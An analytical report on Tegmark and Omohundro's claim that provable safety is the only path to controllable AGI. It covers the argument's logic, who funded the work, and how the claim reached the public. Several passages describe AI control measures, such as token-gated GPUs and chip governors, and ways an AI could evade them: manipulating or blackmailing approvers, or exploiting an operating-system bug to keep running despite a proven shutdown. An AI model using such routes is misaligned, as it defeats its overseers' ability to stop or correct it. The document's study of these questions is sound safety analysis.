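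The problems vary widely in difficulty. A student could start on the sorting example, but the governance problem includes stopping the first company with superintelligence from capturing its national government. Some proposed solutions create new problems. A chip that erases its keys when it detects an attack protects them from thieves but also gives vandals an easy way to disable the chip.

FLI influenced one application in the paper through a technical idea rather than a grant. Tegmark and Omohundro credited Aguirre, one of FLI's founders and leaders, with the idea of a GPU that works only while it receives a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could slow down an AI system by issuing fewer tokens, or shut it down by issuing none.

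### What the word "only" claims

Tegmark and Omohundro used "only" in several ways, and the differences matter:

| Place in the paper | What proof is the only way to get | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Controllable AGI | None |
| Abstract | A guarantee of safe, controlled AGI | None |
| Section on proof-carrying code | A guaranteed solution to the control problem | "appears to be" |
| Start of the main argument | Avoiding existential risk | "likely" |
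| End of the main argument | A guaranteed solution to the control problem | "may be" |

The title makes one of the strongest claims, has no qualification and is the part that most people will see. It also drops the word "guarantees" from the abstract, which changes the argument. The abstract's claim needs these steps:

1. No system can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is.
2. If a valid proof with true assumptions shows that an AGI cannot break its safety requirements, then it won't break them.
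3. Without a proof, evidence of safety always leaves open the possibility that it will.
4. Therefore, only proof guarantees a safe, controlled AGI.

The title needs an extra premise to get any further:

5. An AGI is controllable only if people have a guarantee that it will stay under control.
6. Therefore, only proof can make AGI controllable.

The abstract's conclusion is close to true by definition if a "guarantee" means certainty about every case. The title's conclusion is about whether people can control AGI at all, and Tegmark and Omohundro never stated the premise that connects the two conclusions. They came closest when they wrote that people need a technology for which a safety proof exists, because a malicious AGI would find and exploit the flaw in any other.

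Tegmark and Omohundro supported this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from the incompleteness theorem behind the problem of AI systems that approve their successors. The completeness theorem shows that if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they concluded that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated.

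This is correct for a machine with a precise description, and showing it doesn't require Gödel. A complete list of the states the machine can reach would either include an unsafe one or prove that the machine is safe. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has too many possible states to list, about 2^8,000,000,000, a number with some 2.4 billion digits. In practice, engineers have systems that nobody has *found* a safety proof for, but that may still be safe.

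In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), researchers proved that many of the basic functions supplied with the Rust language are free of certain memory errors. They found no previously unknown memory safety vulnerabilities. Testing had apparently caught them already, but the proofs added assurance about every input within their scope. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly distinguished a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people can be extremely confident that it is. They wanted proof because a clever adversary can fake other kinds of evidence. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that control is impossible without one.

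Proof could be "the only path" to controllable AGI and still be impossible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody could prove an AGI safe even if someone managed to build a safe one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove an AGI would keep its original goal, except for a "fictitious AGI" that needs an impossible amount of computing. A reader who accepts that proof is the only path and shares Goertzel's doubts should conclude that AGI is uncontrollable, and would have a reason to oppose building it rather than fund proofs.

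The missing premise matters to funders as well as to the logic of the argument. Tegmark and Omohundro introduced their main argument by asking why humanity should devote resources to such a complex proposal. Earlier they had cited an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research in 2023, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery. They then asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. A donor can compare the costs and benefits of proof with those of other approaches if several are promising, but not if proof is the only one that can work.

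### The case for demanding a guarantee

The best argument for the premise is that small risks add up. Suppose that an AGI has a 0.999 chance of staying under control in each of 100 independent trials. A trial might be a day of operation or a dangerous task. The chance that it stays under control throughout is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

If control works 99.9% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in 100 trials is about 9.5%. The chance that it never fails drops to about 37% over 1,000 trials and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000. An AGI that millions of people use would go through 10,000 trials quickly. A reliability of 99.9% is far too low if one failure could be permanent.

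The calculation depends on the trials being independent. If the whole 0.001 risk comes from one hidden design flaw, then either every trial succeeds or every trial fails, and the chance of getting through all 100 is still 0.999. In general, that chance lies between 0.9 and 0.999, depending on how the failures are correlated.

An adversary makes failure much more likely, because adversaries look for situations where control fails. Suppose that control fails in one situation in 1,000, and that an attacker with a private copy of the system can test 5,000 of them. The chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The attacker can then recreate that situation in the real system, so the 99.9% success rate no longer applies. Tegmark and Omohundro had reason to expect attackers to have copies, because someone had leaked one of Meta's language models within a week of Meta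 letting academics use it. They also cited a theoretical result that if training makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't eliminate it, some prompts can still bring it back.

Proof could stop the risks from adding up. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) makes this argument about ordinary software security. Companies constantly decide, usually under pressure, which flaws to fix first, and some of those decisions will be wrong. A company that adopts a specification ruling out a whole category of flaw decides once for the whole category. If control of AGI works the same way, replacing thousands of chances to fail with one careful decision could be very valuable.

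### Stated risks and uncertain assumptions

Engineers in other fields estimate how likely a failure is, decide what likelihood is acceptable and design to meet it, without guarantees of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro's model for regulating AI was the US Food and Drug Administration, which they said makes companies "prove" that their drugs meet safety standards. But drug companies do this with clinical trials, which give estimates of harm and can't rule out every bad reaction.

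Tegmark made the same comparison in *Provably Safe AI* but weakened his demand. He proposed banning AGI without provable safety bounds, then added "without quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared these to the percentage of patients who suffer side effects. Limiting risk to a number is a much weaker requirement than making harm impossible. The 2023 paper also included this weaker requirement, since one of its challenge problems is to prove that bad outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits". If meeting such a limit counts as control, the premise that control requires a guarantee of safety is false by its authors' own standards. They could reply that the limit itself needs a proof, but that proof would guarantee only a level of risk, and other methods might be able to establish an acceptable level too.

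Even some people who think superintelligence would kill everyone don't ask for proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people Omohundro thanked in 2023, later made that case in a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, answers "No", says that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, and accepts that society should take "justified risks". It objects to building superintelligence now because the danger is extreme, not because a small risk remains.

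A proof also leaves some risk because its assumptions may be false, as Tegmark had acknowledged in 2015. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a paper on using AI to fix bugs with machine-checked proofs, points out that a verified kernel or compiler "holds only under assumptions its authors make explicit". For an AGI, these would include assumptions about the hardware, the checker, the specification and the outside world. If a proof depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 0.999 chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 0.990. With 100 such assumptions, it is about 0.905, the same figure that was used to argue that proofs are needed.

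Proof still has an advantage when an AGI runs for many trials. If the truth of the assumptions doesn't change between trials, the AGI whose proof rests on ten assumptions has the same 0.990 chance of staying safe over 100 trials or 10,000, while the AGI without a proof becomes almost certain to fail. This is a better argument for proof than the claim that nothing else can provide control.

Adversaries can reduce that advantage by attacking the assumptions behind a proof. Omohundro acknowledged this in the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*. An engineer may have an accurate model of how steel beams bend, he wrote, but an adversary could tamper with the beams during manufacture so that the model no longer applies. The proof then has to cover the steelworks as well. *After Cheap Discovery* also warns that a company whose code fails a proof may weaken the specification until the code passes,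 which is hard to spot because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. Repeated changes to the specification replace one careful decision with many, so the risk starts to add up again.

Omohundro later made a narrower claim in an online comment. He called formal modelling "the only practical way to have these assurances", meaning assurances that a specified class of adversaries cannot break specified safety rules, such as a rule against leaking cryptographic keys. This claim is close to the abstract's version of the argument, and it doesn't need the premise that control requires a guarantee. In May 2024, he and Tegmark co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposed a family of approaches instead of a single path.

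## 2022–2024: Who paid, how much and for what

Tegmark and Omohundro asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The donors closest to them gave far less, and almost none of that money was labelled as funding for proofs. Only one grant description below includes the word "provably", where it refers to a different idea.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Date | Stated purpose | Provable safety named? |
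|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not public | Beneficial AI Foundation | $1,990,000 | 2023–24 | Not public | Unknown |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | University of California, Berkeley | $440,300 | Probably 2023–24 | None given | No |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Good Ventures Foundation | $314,200 | Probably 2023–24 | None given | No |
| Jaan Tallinn | Tegmark's group at MIT | $1,000,000 | 2023 | General support | No |
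| Jaan Tallinn | Projects on controls for AI chips | $3,599,000 | 2024 | General support or prototypes | No |
| FLI | Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 | Probably 2022 | Setting up and funding it | No |
| FLI | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $481,000 | 2023 | Work with a Berkeley research centre | Only "provably beneficial" |
| FLI | Four policy and forecasting groups | $1,548,000 | 2023 | General support | No |
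| FLI | Eleven other organisations | $6,559,000 | 2023 | Various | No |
| FLI | Five grants for work on AI chips | $1,000,000 | 2024 | General support | No |
| FLI | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $365,000 | 2024 | None given | No |

The rows shouldn't be added up, because the Beneficial AI Foundation's grants came out of the income in the top row.

### The Beneficial AI Foundation's accounts

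If anyone paid for proofs in these years, it was probably Tegmark's own Beneficial AI Foundation. US tax authorities recognised it as a charity in March 2023, according to PlainCharity, a directory of non-profits. Grantable, another directory, gives these figures from its tax returns:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | None | $1,865,000 | $125,000 |
| Expenses | $821 | $644,009 | $670,550 |
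| Assets at the end of the year | None | $1,230,297 | $720,808 |

The figures are roughly consistent. Revenue minus expenses comes to $1,220,170 by the end of 2023, about $10,000 less than the foundation's assets. In 2024 the foundation spent $545,550 more than it received, and its assets fell by $509,489. Unpaid bills could explain both gaps, since total assets are counted before subtracting debts. PlainCharity lists the same revenue and assets for the latest year, but this isn't independent confirmation because both directories use tax data.

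The Beneficial AI Foundation's donors are probably not public. US law makes private foundations publish the names of their large donors but lets public charities keep them confidential, and the foundation is probably a public charity. Cause IQ lists its 2022 return as a 990-EZ, a short form that private foundations can't use. Grantable labels its return a 990-PF, the form for private foundations, but this is probably a mistake, because Grantable puts the same label on FLI's return, and FLI files the ordinary Form 990. SFF's lists of recipients for the second half of 2023 and for 2024 don't include the foundation, though Tallinn may still have given to it directly.

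Impala, a fundraising database, lists two recipients of the foundation's grants, with total giving of $440,300 to Berkeley and $314,200 to the Good Ventures Foundation. Impala puts the foundation's 2024 grants at $360,300, so the remaining $394,200 of the $754,500 total must belong to another year. It also gives the median first-year grant as about $197,000. With two recipients, the median is the same as the average, so their first grants came to about $394,000 together, almost exactly the remaining amount. The foundation therefore seems to have paid both recipients in 2023 and again in 2024, although Grantable counts just two grants across all years.

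On that reading, the foundation spent about $250,000 on everything other than grants in 2023 and $310,000 in 2024, enough to pay a few researchers at most. None of it went to Tegmark, who worked two hours a week as unpaid president and treasurer. The directories don't break the spending down further, but the foundation mentioned staff research and university partnerships in its job listing.

Neither grant has a stated purpose. Berkeley is home to Stuart Russell and many specialists in formal methods, but it is a very large university, and the recipient's name doesn't identify a department. The payments to Good Ventures are stranger, because Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna make grants, is far richer than Tegmark's foundation. Impala lists no reason for these payments, so they can't be counted as spending on proofs.

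The accounts show that the foundation had no income until 2023, five years after the talk to which Tegmark traced his interest in the approach. Donations to the foundation therefore can't have given him the idea, although they may have helped him develop it. There is also little sign that the 2023 paper attracted much new money, since the foundation's income fell by 93% the following year. Its backers may have given it enough for several years at the start.

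### Tallinn's million dollars for MIT

In the second half of 2023, Tallinn gave $1,000,000 to Tegmark's research group at MIT, the largest sum he gave any group on SFF's list for that round. SFF's assessors had also been considering the group, and their process arrived at $223,000. According to a note under the list (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), Tallinn decided on the larger amount himself before the round ended.

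SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Each assessor estimates how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. A program then goes through the assessors in turn, each time giving some money to the applicant that assessor values most at that point.

Suppose that two assessors, Anna and Ben, have $200,000 each to give to three projects. They score the first and second $100,000 for each project like this:

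| Project | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, then 6 | 8, then 5 |
| Y | 7, then 3 | 4, then 1 |
| Z | 0, then 0 | 6, then 2 |

1. Anna's first $100,000 goes to X, which she scores at 10.
2. X already has its first $100,000, so Ben would get only 5 from adding to it. His money goes to Z, which he scores at 6.
3. Anna now scores more money for X at 6 and the first money for Y at 7, so she funds Y.
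4. Ben's best remaining choice is X, at 5.

X gets $200,000, and Y and Z get $100,000 each. Z gets funding even though Anna thinks Z is worthless. SFF designed the process this way because it would rather fund projects that excite at least one assessor than projects that everyone finds acceptable.

In the real round, six assessors discussed and revised their scores over several meetings. The donors used similar curves to set how far they deferred to each assessor, and could then adjust the final amounts. Donors can also make grants that the process didn't recommend, so Tallinn broke no rule.

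Under SFF's system, a grant of $223,000 means that the assessors thought the next dollar would be more useful elsewhere, given a limited budget and the other applications. It doesn't imply a low opinion of provable safety. SFF's process recommended $9.16 million in total that round, and a further $9.62 million came through a parallel scheme called Lightspeed Grants. The assessors were also judging a whole research group. The grant's stated purpose was general support, so Tegmark's group could spend it on any of its work.

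That work included mechanistic interpretability, which the proposal in the 2023 paper relied on to turn trained networks into ordinary programs. The money could therefore have helped with provable safety even if nobody in the group wrote a proof. But the same research appeals to people who have no interest in proofs, and SFF gave no reason for Tallinn's decision. It also gave no exact date, so the grant may have come before or after the paper of 6 September.

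By then, Tallinn and Tegmark had sat on FLI's board together for nine years. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page stated that donors do not influence FLI's positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". A later version describes him as a past donor who takes part in decisions as one of five directors. Tallinn is the only donor FLI has acknowledged as having a say in its positions, and he also made the largest known gift to Tegmark's research in this period. Patron and researcher were therefore closely connected, but this doesn't show that Tallinn wanted any particular conclusion about proofs.

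### What FLI paid for in 2023

FLI was the other donor in the same SFF round, where it funded four organisations:

- **The Centre for Long-Term Resilience** ($769,000), a British think tank that works on extreme risks.
- **The Future Society** ($365,000), which works on AI governance.
- **Oxford China Policy Lab** ($252,000), a group of researchers based at the University of Oxford.
- **AI Impacts** ($162,000), which studies how AI might develop.

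None of them is a formal-methods group.

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes 16 grants totalling $8,588,000, including the same four in the same amounts. The largest was $1,858,000 in general support for FAR.AI, which hosted Tegmark's talk on provably safe AI that year. Another $1,401,000 went to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The rest paid for things like courses on existential risk at the University of Chicago, a policy training programme at Berkeley and a project on consulting the public about AI. FLI also named four new research fellows and promised "millions of dollars" over three years for studies of nuclear war.

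FLI has published two different totals for its 2023 grants, which makes it harder to tell how complete the list of 16 is. Its *Statements of Financial Position* gives $9,856,990, while its later *Audited Financial Statements* gives $9,199,231. The audited accounts list $657,760 separately as "contracts and awards", which is within a dollar of the difference, so FLI almost certainly moved that spending out of the grants total. The 16 grants make up about 93% of the audited total. The remaining $600,000 or so could include a small grant for verification, but FLI plainly had no large programme of that kind in 2023.

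The grant whose description mentions provability was $481,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the non-profit that had once channelled Tallinn's money to SFF. The money was to help the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which aims to turn AI research "towards provably beneficial systems".

Russell's version of "provably beneficial" mostly concerns how a machine should behave when it is unsure what people want. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. If the robot simply acts, the average result is (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If it lets the owner switch it off first, the owner stops the bad action and allows the good one, so the average is (6 + 0)/2 = 3. For any action of unknown value *U*, the same reasoning gives

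E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the average result of leaving the choice to the owner, and the right side is the best the robot can do by choosing for itself. So as long as the owner judges the action correctly, a robot that cares only about its owner's interests has no reason to disable its off switch.

This proof about an idealised robot explains why a machine might have reason to accept correction. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machine-checked proofs about real programs and chips, which would hold even if the AI was hostile. Both kinds of work use mathematics to make AI safer, but a grant for one doesn't count as funding for the other.

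### Controls built into chips

In 2024, FLI funded work closer to the 2023 paper, with five grants for "flexible hardware-enabled governors", or FlexHEGs. These are devices attached to AI chips that would enforce rules on how the chips are used. For example, a governor might block a very large training job that has no licence. This is close to Aguirre's idea of a GPU that stops when its supply of tokens runs out.

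According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organised the round, FLI's $1,000,000 went as follows:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| University of Southern California | $493,000 |
| Oregon State University | $254,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $209,000 |
| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $23,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $21,000 |

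Tallinn gave $2,699,000 in the same round, and Blake Borgeson gave $400,000 across the two sets of projects. Tallinn also granted $900,000 that year to build prototypes, assuming two identical $100,000 entries are different grants. In total, Tallinn put about three and a half times as much into chip governors in 2024 as he had given to Tegmark's MIT group.

A governor can be useful without a proof. Engineers could build one, attack it for a year and sell it if nobody breaks in, as they do with most secure hardware. To make it the *provably compliant hardware* of the 2023 paper, they would also have to prove that it meets a specification. All nine grants in the FlexHEG round were for general support, so their descriptions don't show whether anyone planned to write such proofs. The money supported a part of Tegmark and Omohundro's programme that many people want for other reasons, such as enforcing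 export controls or an international treaty.

Tallinn also gave $613,000 through SFF in 2024 to the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, including $300,000 for its modelling software CatColab. He gave another $135,000 to a project called AGI Inherent Non-Safety, which, judging by its name, probably argues that no proof or other method can make AGI safe.

FLI's audited grants for 2024 came to $7,262,618, but the accounts don't name the recipients. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $365,000 from FLI to that organisation. Subtracting this and the chip grants leaves about $5.9 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes its grantmaking as support for "promising work aligned with our mission", which could cover verification along with almost anything else in AI safety.

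### Where most of Buterin's money went

All these grants are much smaller than the $372,709,520 FLI recorded in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, which was about 40 times its total for 2023. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million in 2022, partly because it also lost $150.8 million on its investments. The financial statement doesn't list the recipients.

FLI probably moved most of Buterin's gift to organisations connected to it, rather than spending it on research. Its later accounts are good evidence for this. In 2024 FLI received $21,136,620 in donations, of which $21,050,000 arrived as investments. The other $86,620 is close to the $85,000 that FLI reported on its website as income from "individual and new donors" that year. FLI said the rest of its costs were "covered out of our endowment". It therefore seems to have recorded money from its endowment as a donation,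 which makes sense if a separate organisation holds the endowment.

The 2023 figures fit this too. Donations were $4,874,714, of which $4,250,000 came as investments and $624,714 as other gifts. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million after starting the year with only $6.3 million in assets, again using "funds functioning as an endowment".

The Future of Life Foundation is one of these connected organisations. Kindora, a directory of grant-makers, lists a $25,025,000 grant from FLI to get it started. Kindora dates this grant to 2025, along with $10,000,000 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but FLI's grants that year totalled $26,724,000, so the two entries can't both be right. The 2024 tax data in Grantable's entry for FLI list supporting the Future of Life Foundation as FLI's purpose, which suggests that the foundation existed before 2025. The grant was most likely made in 2022, because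 FLI's totals for 2021, 2023 and 2024 are too small to include it.

Neither directory lists verification as part of the foundation's work, but a grant to set up an organisation shows very little about what it later funds. The grant to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation is even harder to trace, because community foundations often pass money on to other charities at a donor's suggestion. Even if both grants date from 2022, more than $337 million of that year's total remains unexplained. If 1% of that eventually went to work on proofs, it would be about $3.4 million, more than the Beneficial AI Foundation's total income up to the end of 2024.

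FLI also paid Tegmark $466,421 in 2022, according to ProPublica. It paid him nothing in the next two years, but related organisations paid him $409,755 in 2023 and $457,840 in 2024. The 2024 pay didn't come from the Beneficial AI Foundation, which lists no pay for him and spent only about $310,000 that year on everything except grants. His income from FLI and related organisations may have supported the 2023 paper's claim more than any research grant did, by giving him time to write and speak about it. But he had many other duties as FLI's president, and nothing in the tax data connects his pay to this work.

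### How much could have gone to proofs

A generous estimate of the identified spending on provable safety is $2 million. This includes about $1 million from the Beneficial AI Foundation, which is everything it spent in 2023 and 2024 (about $1,315,000) minus the $314,200 for Good Ventures. The rest is the whole of Tallinn's grant to MIT. FLI gave about $16.5 million to other organisations in 2023 and 2024.

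The $2 million almost certainly overstates that spending, because it counts every dollar given to Berkeley and the MIT group as money for work on proofs. It also leaves out the chip grants, any verification work among FLI's unidentified grants, and whatever the organisations holding Buterin's money paid for, so the total from all these donors could be higher or lower than $2 million.

Research papers could narrow the range, since scientists usually thank their funders even when a grant was for general support, but the 2023 paper names no funder. It is mostly an argument about what other people should build, with no experiments to pay for. Its main cost was probably the time spent writing it, which a salary can cover without any grant for provable safety.

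## 2023–2024: How the claim reached the public and other funders

Tegmark and Omohundro needed very little money to publicise their argument. They posted the paper online as a preprint, without journal review. The title page listed their affiliations as MIT and Omohundro's company, and didn't mention FLI. Over the next three months they presented the argument on a podcast run by FLI, at an event held by one of FLI's grantees, and at TED, which has a far larger audience than either.

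### FLI's podcast

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released an interview with Omohundro on 6 October 2023, exactly a month after the date on the paper. On the episode's page, FLI disclosed its own connection to the paper, describing it as one he had "co-authored with FLI President Max Tegmark".

In the Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro put the claim almost as strongly as the paper's title. He said that "some variant of what we're proposing is really the only way forward". The phrase "some variant" allows for a different design that gives the same protection, but he argued that without something equivalent, an AGI would find a way to break in.

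He also narrowed the proofs to whether the actions a language model proposed were safe. He and Tegmark didn't propose to prove things about the model itself, he said, because people might never understand one well enough. He even thought people could build these controls without any progress in mechanistic interpretability.

The host, Gus Docker, asked how anyone could write a formal rule against something like deception. Omohundro replied that people could begin with much cruder rules, and compared them to the guardrail on a mountain road, which stops cars from going over the cliff without defining good driving. He admitted that a crude rule can also be terrible. A rule that only required stopping technology from killing people could be satisfied by locking everybody in cities without electricity.

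Omohundro suggested an early rule for a DNA synthesis machine might require a signature from the director of the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency. A small program could check the signature with near certainty. But the check would show only that the director had approved the order, and he had said earlier in the interview that an AGI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail people. Approving the order would still depend on the kind of human judgement he wanted to remove from the machine's operation.

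Docker also asked whether a guarantee was too much to demand, since engineers normally work with probabilities. Omohundro answered that aircraft designers mostly worry about accidents like bird strikes, whereas an AGI would be an adversary that gets better every year. When asked for a working example, even a toy one, he said "we don't yet" have one.

One of his stories suggests how expensive proofs were at the time. A friend's blockchain company had hired specialists to verify its program of about 1,000 lines. Verifying all of it would have taken years and cost far too much, so they verified only the 20 most important lines.

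Omohundro also overstated some of the evidence in conversation. Speaking from memory, as he acknowledged, he said Meta's system had proved about 87% of the roughly 40,000 theorems in the Metamath library. The paper gives 82.6% and 23,000, but neither difference affects the argument much.

He began the interview by saying that the paper was "making some waves" and that Tegmark had just given it to Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister at the time. He didn't say whether Netanyahu had read it or acted on it.

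FLI gave the claim a friendly platform, but Docker asked tough questions. The full interview covered the problem of writing rules, the lack of a working example and the danger of a dictator controlling the system, none of which the paper's title conveys.

### Tegmark's two talks

Tegmark, FLI's president, spoke at a FAR.AI event on 9 December 2023. FAR.AI had received FLI's largest identified grant of that year. FAR.AI could spend the grant on anything, so it might have helped to pay for the event, but an AI safety group would have had reason to invite Tegmark anyway.

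In that talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he called provably safe AI "a radical approach to AI safety" and did not call it the only one. He was just as confident about what a proof would achieve, since he still wanted harm to be physically impossible. He proposed banning AGI without provable safety bounds, but he also accepted quantitative bounds, so proof would not have been the only legal path. He also used the very short talk to tell the audience that his group at MIT was hiring people for this work.

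Omohundro and Tegmark publicised different halves of the paper, and someone who heard both could reasonably wonder whether they were describing the same proposal. The podcast was mostly about machines that check what an AI asks them to do, and the FAR.AI talk was mostly about turning a neural network into a program that people can verify. Omohundro used guardrails to explain why the plan would work, while Tegmark opened by saying that guardrails only "try" to prevent harm and that trying isn't enough against a superintelligent adversary.

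Tegmark's example was a small network that he and Ziming Liu had trained to add binary numbers. An automatic tool analyzed the network and generated a Python program that did the same job. They then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data.

Tegmark used the same example in his TED talk, *How to Keep AI Under Control*, which was online by 22 December. He told this much larger audience that provably safe AI is possible but will take time and work. He also argued that people can have most of the benefits of AI without superintelligence, and that they should pause the race to build it rather than pause AI. TED is a non-profit that asks viewers to support it by becoming members, and there is no sign that FLI paid for the talk.

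In this version, if safety proofs are possible but years away, it makes sense to delay superintelligence until they are ready. This fitted FLI's existing campaign, because Tegmark had led its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

Mayer (2023) responded sceptically to the TED talk in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Mayer asked how anyone could prove that a program adds correctly without already having a correct program for addition. This is possible because a specification can define the correct result without describing how to calculate it.

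Binary addition works through the columns from right to left. In column *i*, let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the two digits, *cᵢ* the digit carried in and *sᵢ* the digit written down. The program handles the column correctly if

*aᵢ* + *bᵢ* + *cᵢ* = *sᵢ* + 2*cᵢ₊₁*

Now multiply each column's equation by its place value, 2ⁱ, and add up all *n* columns. Nothing is carried into the first column, and every later carry appears once on each side and cancels out, apart from the last. This leaves

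*A* + *B* = *S* + 2ⁿ*cₙ*

Here *A* and *B* are the original numbers and *S* is the number written in the *n* columns. *S* and the final carry together give the right answer, however long the numbers are. The specification is just this last equation, which relies on the long-settled mathematical definition of "plus".

Mayer accepted that stating what is correct is usually easier than computing it. His main objection was that nobody has an equation like this for the real world. A formal rule against killing humans has to define a human first, and he was worried that Tegmark hadn't mentioned this problem. The example in the talk therefore succeeded on the kind of task where the hardest part of the proposal, specifying what is correct, is already solved.

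Mayer also imagined a program with a proof that it will switch itself off within a day. The program could exploit a bug in the operating system, rewrite itself and keep running, because the proof would cover only the original program. Tegmark and Omohundro had tried to address this in their paper by calling for verified operating systems and chips. Mayer's reaction suggests the talk didn't make this part of the plan clear.

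### What happened to the word "only"

The press was more cautious than the paper. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* called the proposal "a possible way" to develop AI safely and omitted the claim that it was the only one. It repeated the promise that proofs would hold even against a superintelligence, but attributed it to the researchers and added that they still faced major technical obstacles. It also identified Tegmark as president of FLI. The Decoder is funded by advertising and subscriptions, and nothing connects the article to FLI funding.

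Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning who runs a widely read blog, called it "quite a good paper" and gave its full title, including "the only path". But his summary focused on the easier problems, such as computer security and privacy. He also saw the danger as people misusing AI rather than AI itself, although Tegmark and Omohundro had warned about both.

| Where the claim appeared | Words used | "Only"? | Guarantee? | Assumptions and difficulties |
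|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the paper by Tegmark and Omohundro | "the only path to controllable AGI" | Yes | No | None |
| Abstract of the same paper | "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" | Yes | Yes | Says that people must specify the requirements |
| Podcast from the Future of Life Institute | "really the only way forward" | Yes, including equivalent designs | Yes | Discussed at length, mostly because the host asked |
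| FAR.AI talk, *Provably Safe AI* | "a radical approach to AI safety" | No | Yes: harm should be impossible | Says that people write the specification, but not how hard this is |
| TED's description of the talk by Tegmark | "an optimistic vision for how we can keep AI under control" | No | No | None |
| Article in The Decoder | "a possible way" | No | Yes, as the researchers' claim | Mentions technical obstacles |

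The promise of a guarantee spread further than the claim that provable safety was the only path. That may be because the guarantee is the proposal's main attraction, while the "only" claim requires an argument about every alternative, which is hard to fit into a short talk or news article. The authors may also have become less attached to that claim. In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro began their essay *Provably Safe AI* by recalling that the 2023 paper had proposed the approach "as a strategy for AI Safety".

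Most people who encountered the idea outside the paper and the podcast therefore saw a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The weaker claim was easier to defend but hid some of the assumptions. The TED talk left out the claim that proof was the only hope and, if Mayer is right, the greatest difficulty with proof.

### Whether FLI adopted the claim

FLI plainly publicised the claim. There is much less evidence that it adopted the claim as its own position.

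The Future of Life Institute made its best-known demand of 2023 before the paper, in a March open letter. The letter asked AI companies to use a proposed pause to agree on safety rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard used in criminal courts, and it is weaker than the physical impossibility Tegmark asked for nine months later. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but their signatures don't show that they supported requiring mathematical proof.

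FLI's advice to the US Senate that summer was also fairly conventional. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Aguirre (2023) offered five principles for overseeing AI and urged Congress to regulate it to "help mitigate" the threats, a much more modest aim than making them impossible. But he published this on 25 July, six weeks before the date on the paper, so it isn't evidence of how FLI responded to the paper's argument.

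On 24 October 2023, less than three weeks after the podcast, Tegmark submitted evidence to a Senate forum on AI as FLI's president. This is a better test of whether FLI was asking for proof, because he could have asked for it on behalf of the whole organisation. FLI introduced his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) as an address on AI innovation with five policy recommendations. The introduction doesn't mention proof, but it is one sentence long and doesn't say what the recommendations were, so it is weak evidence that proof wasn't the main message.

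FLI also had a chance to present provable safety as part of its identity in 2024, when it responded to the Senate's plan for AI policy. It introduced Tegmark as an MIT professor and author who had led the pause letter, but didn't mention provable safety. The descriptions of FLI's grants for AI chip controls that year didn't mention it either.

FLI's president, Tegmark, believed strongly in proof, and FLI gave him and his co-author publicity while continuing to ask governments for ordinary regulation and a pause. If FLI had accepted the only-path claim, it would have had a strong reason to ask for proof everywhere and to fund little else, but it didn't behave that way. This suggests that the claim was more Tegmark's than FLI's, though FLI's policy papers may still demand proof somewhere.

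### ARIA and the citation

The claim also reached the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. ARIA spends public money, so its interest would suggest that the idea had moved beyond Tegmark's circle of donors. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, Dalrymple (2023) described an area that ARIA might fund and listed 57 sources, the second of which was the paper by Tegmark and Omohundro.

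David Dalrymple, an ARIA programme director, agreed with them on many points. He argued that testing won't be reliable enough for AI that can exploit situations beyond human experience, and he called proof a "critical but underexplored" foundation for checking AI. By his count, fewer than 0.4% of papers at the leading AI conferences mentioned formal methods. Researchers mostly relied on benchmarks (sets of test questions), and he objected that the statistics behind them are strictly valid only for an infinitely large test.

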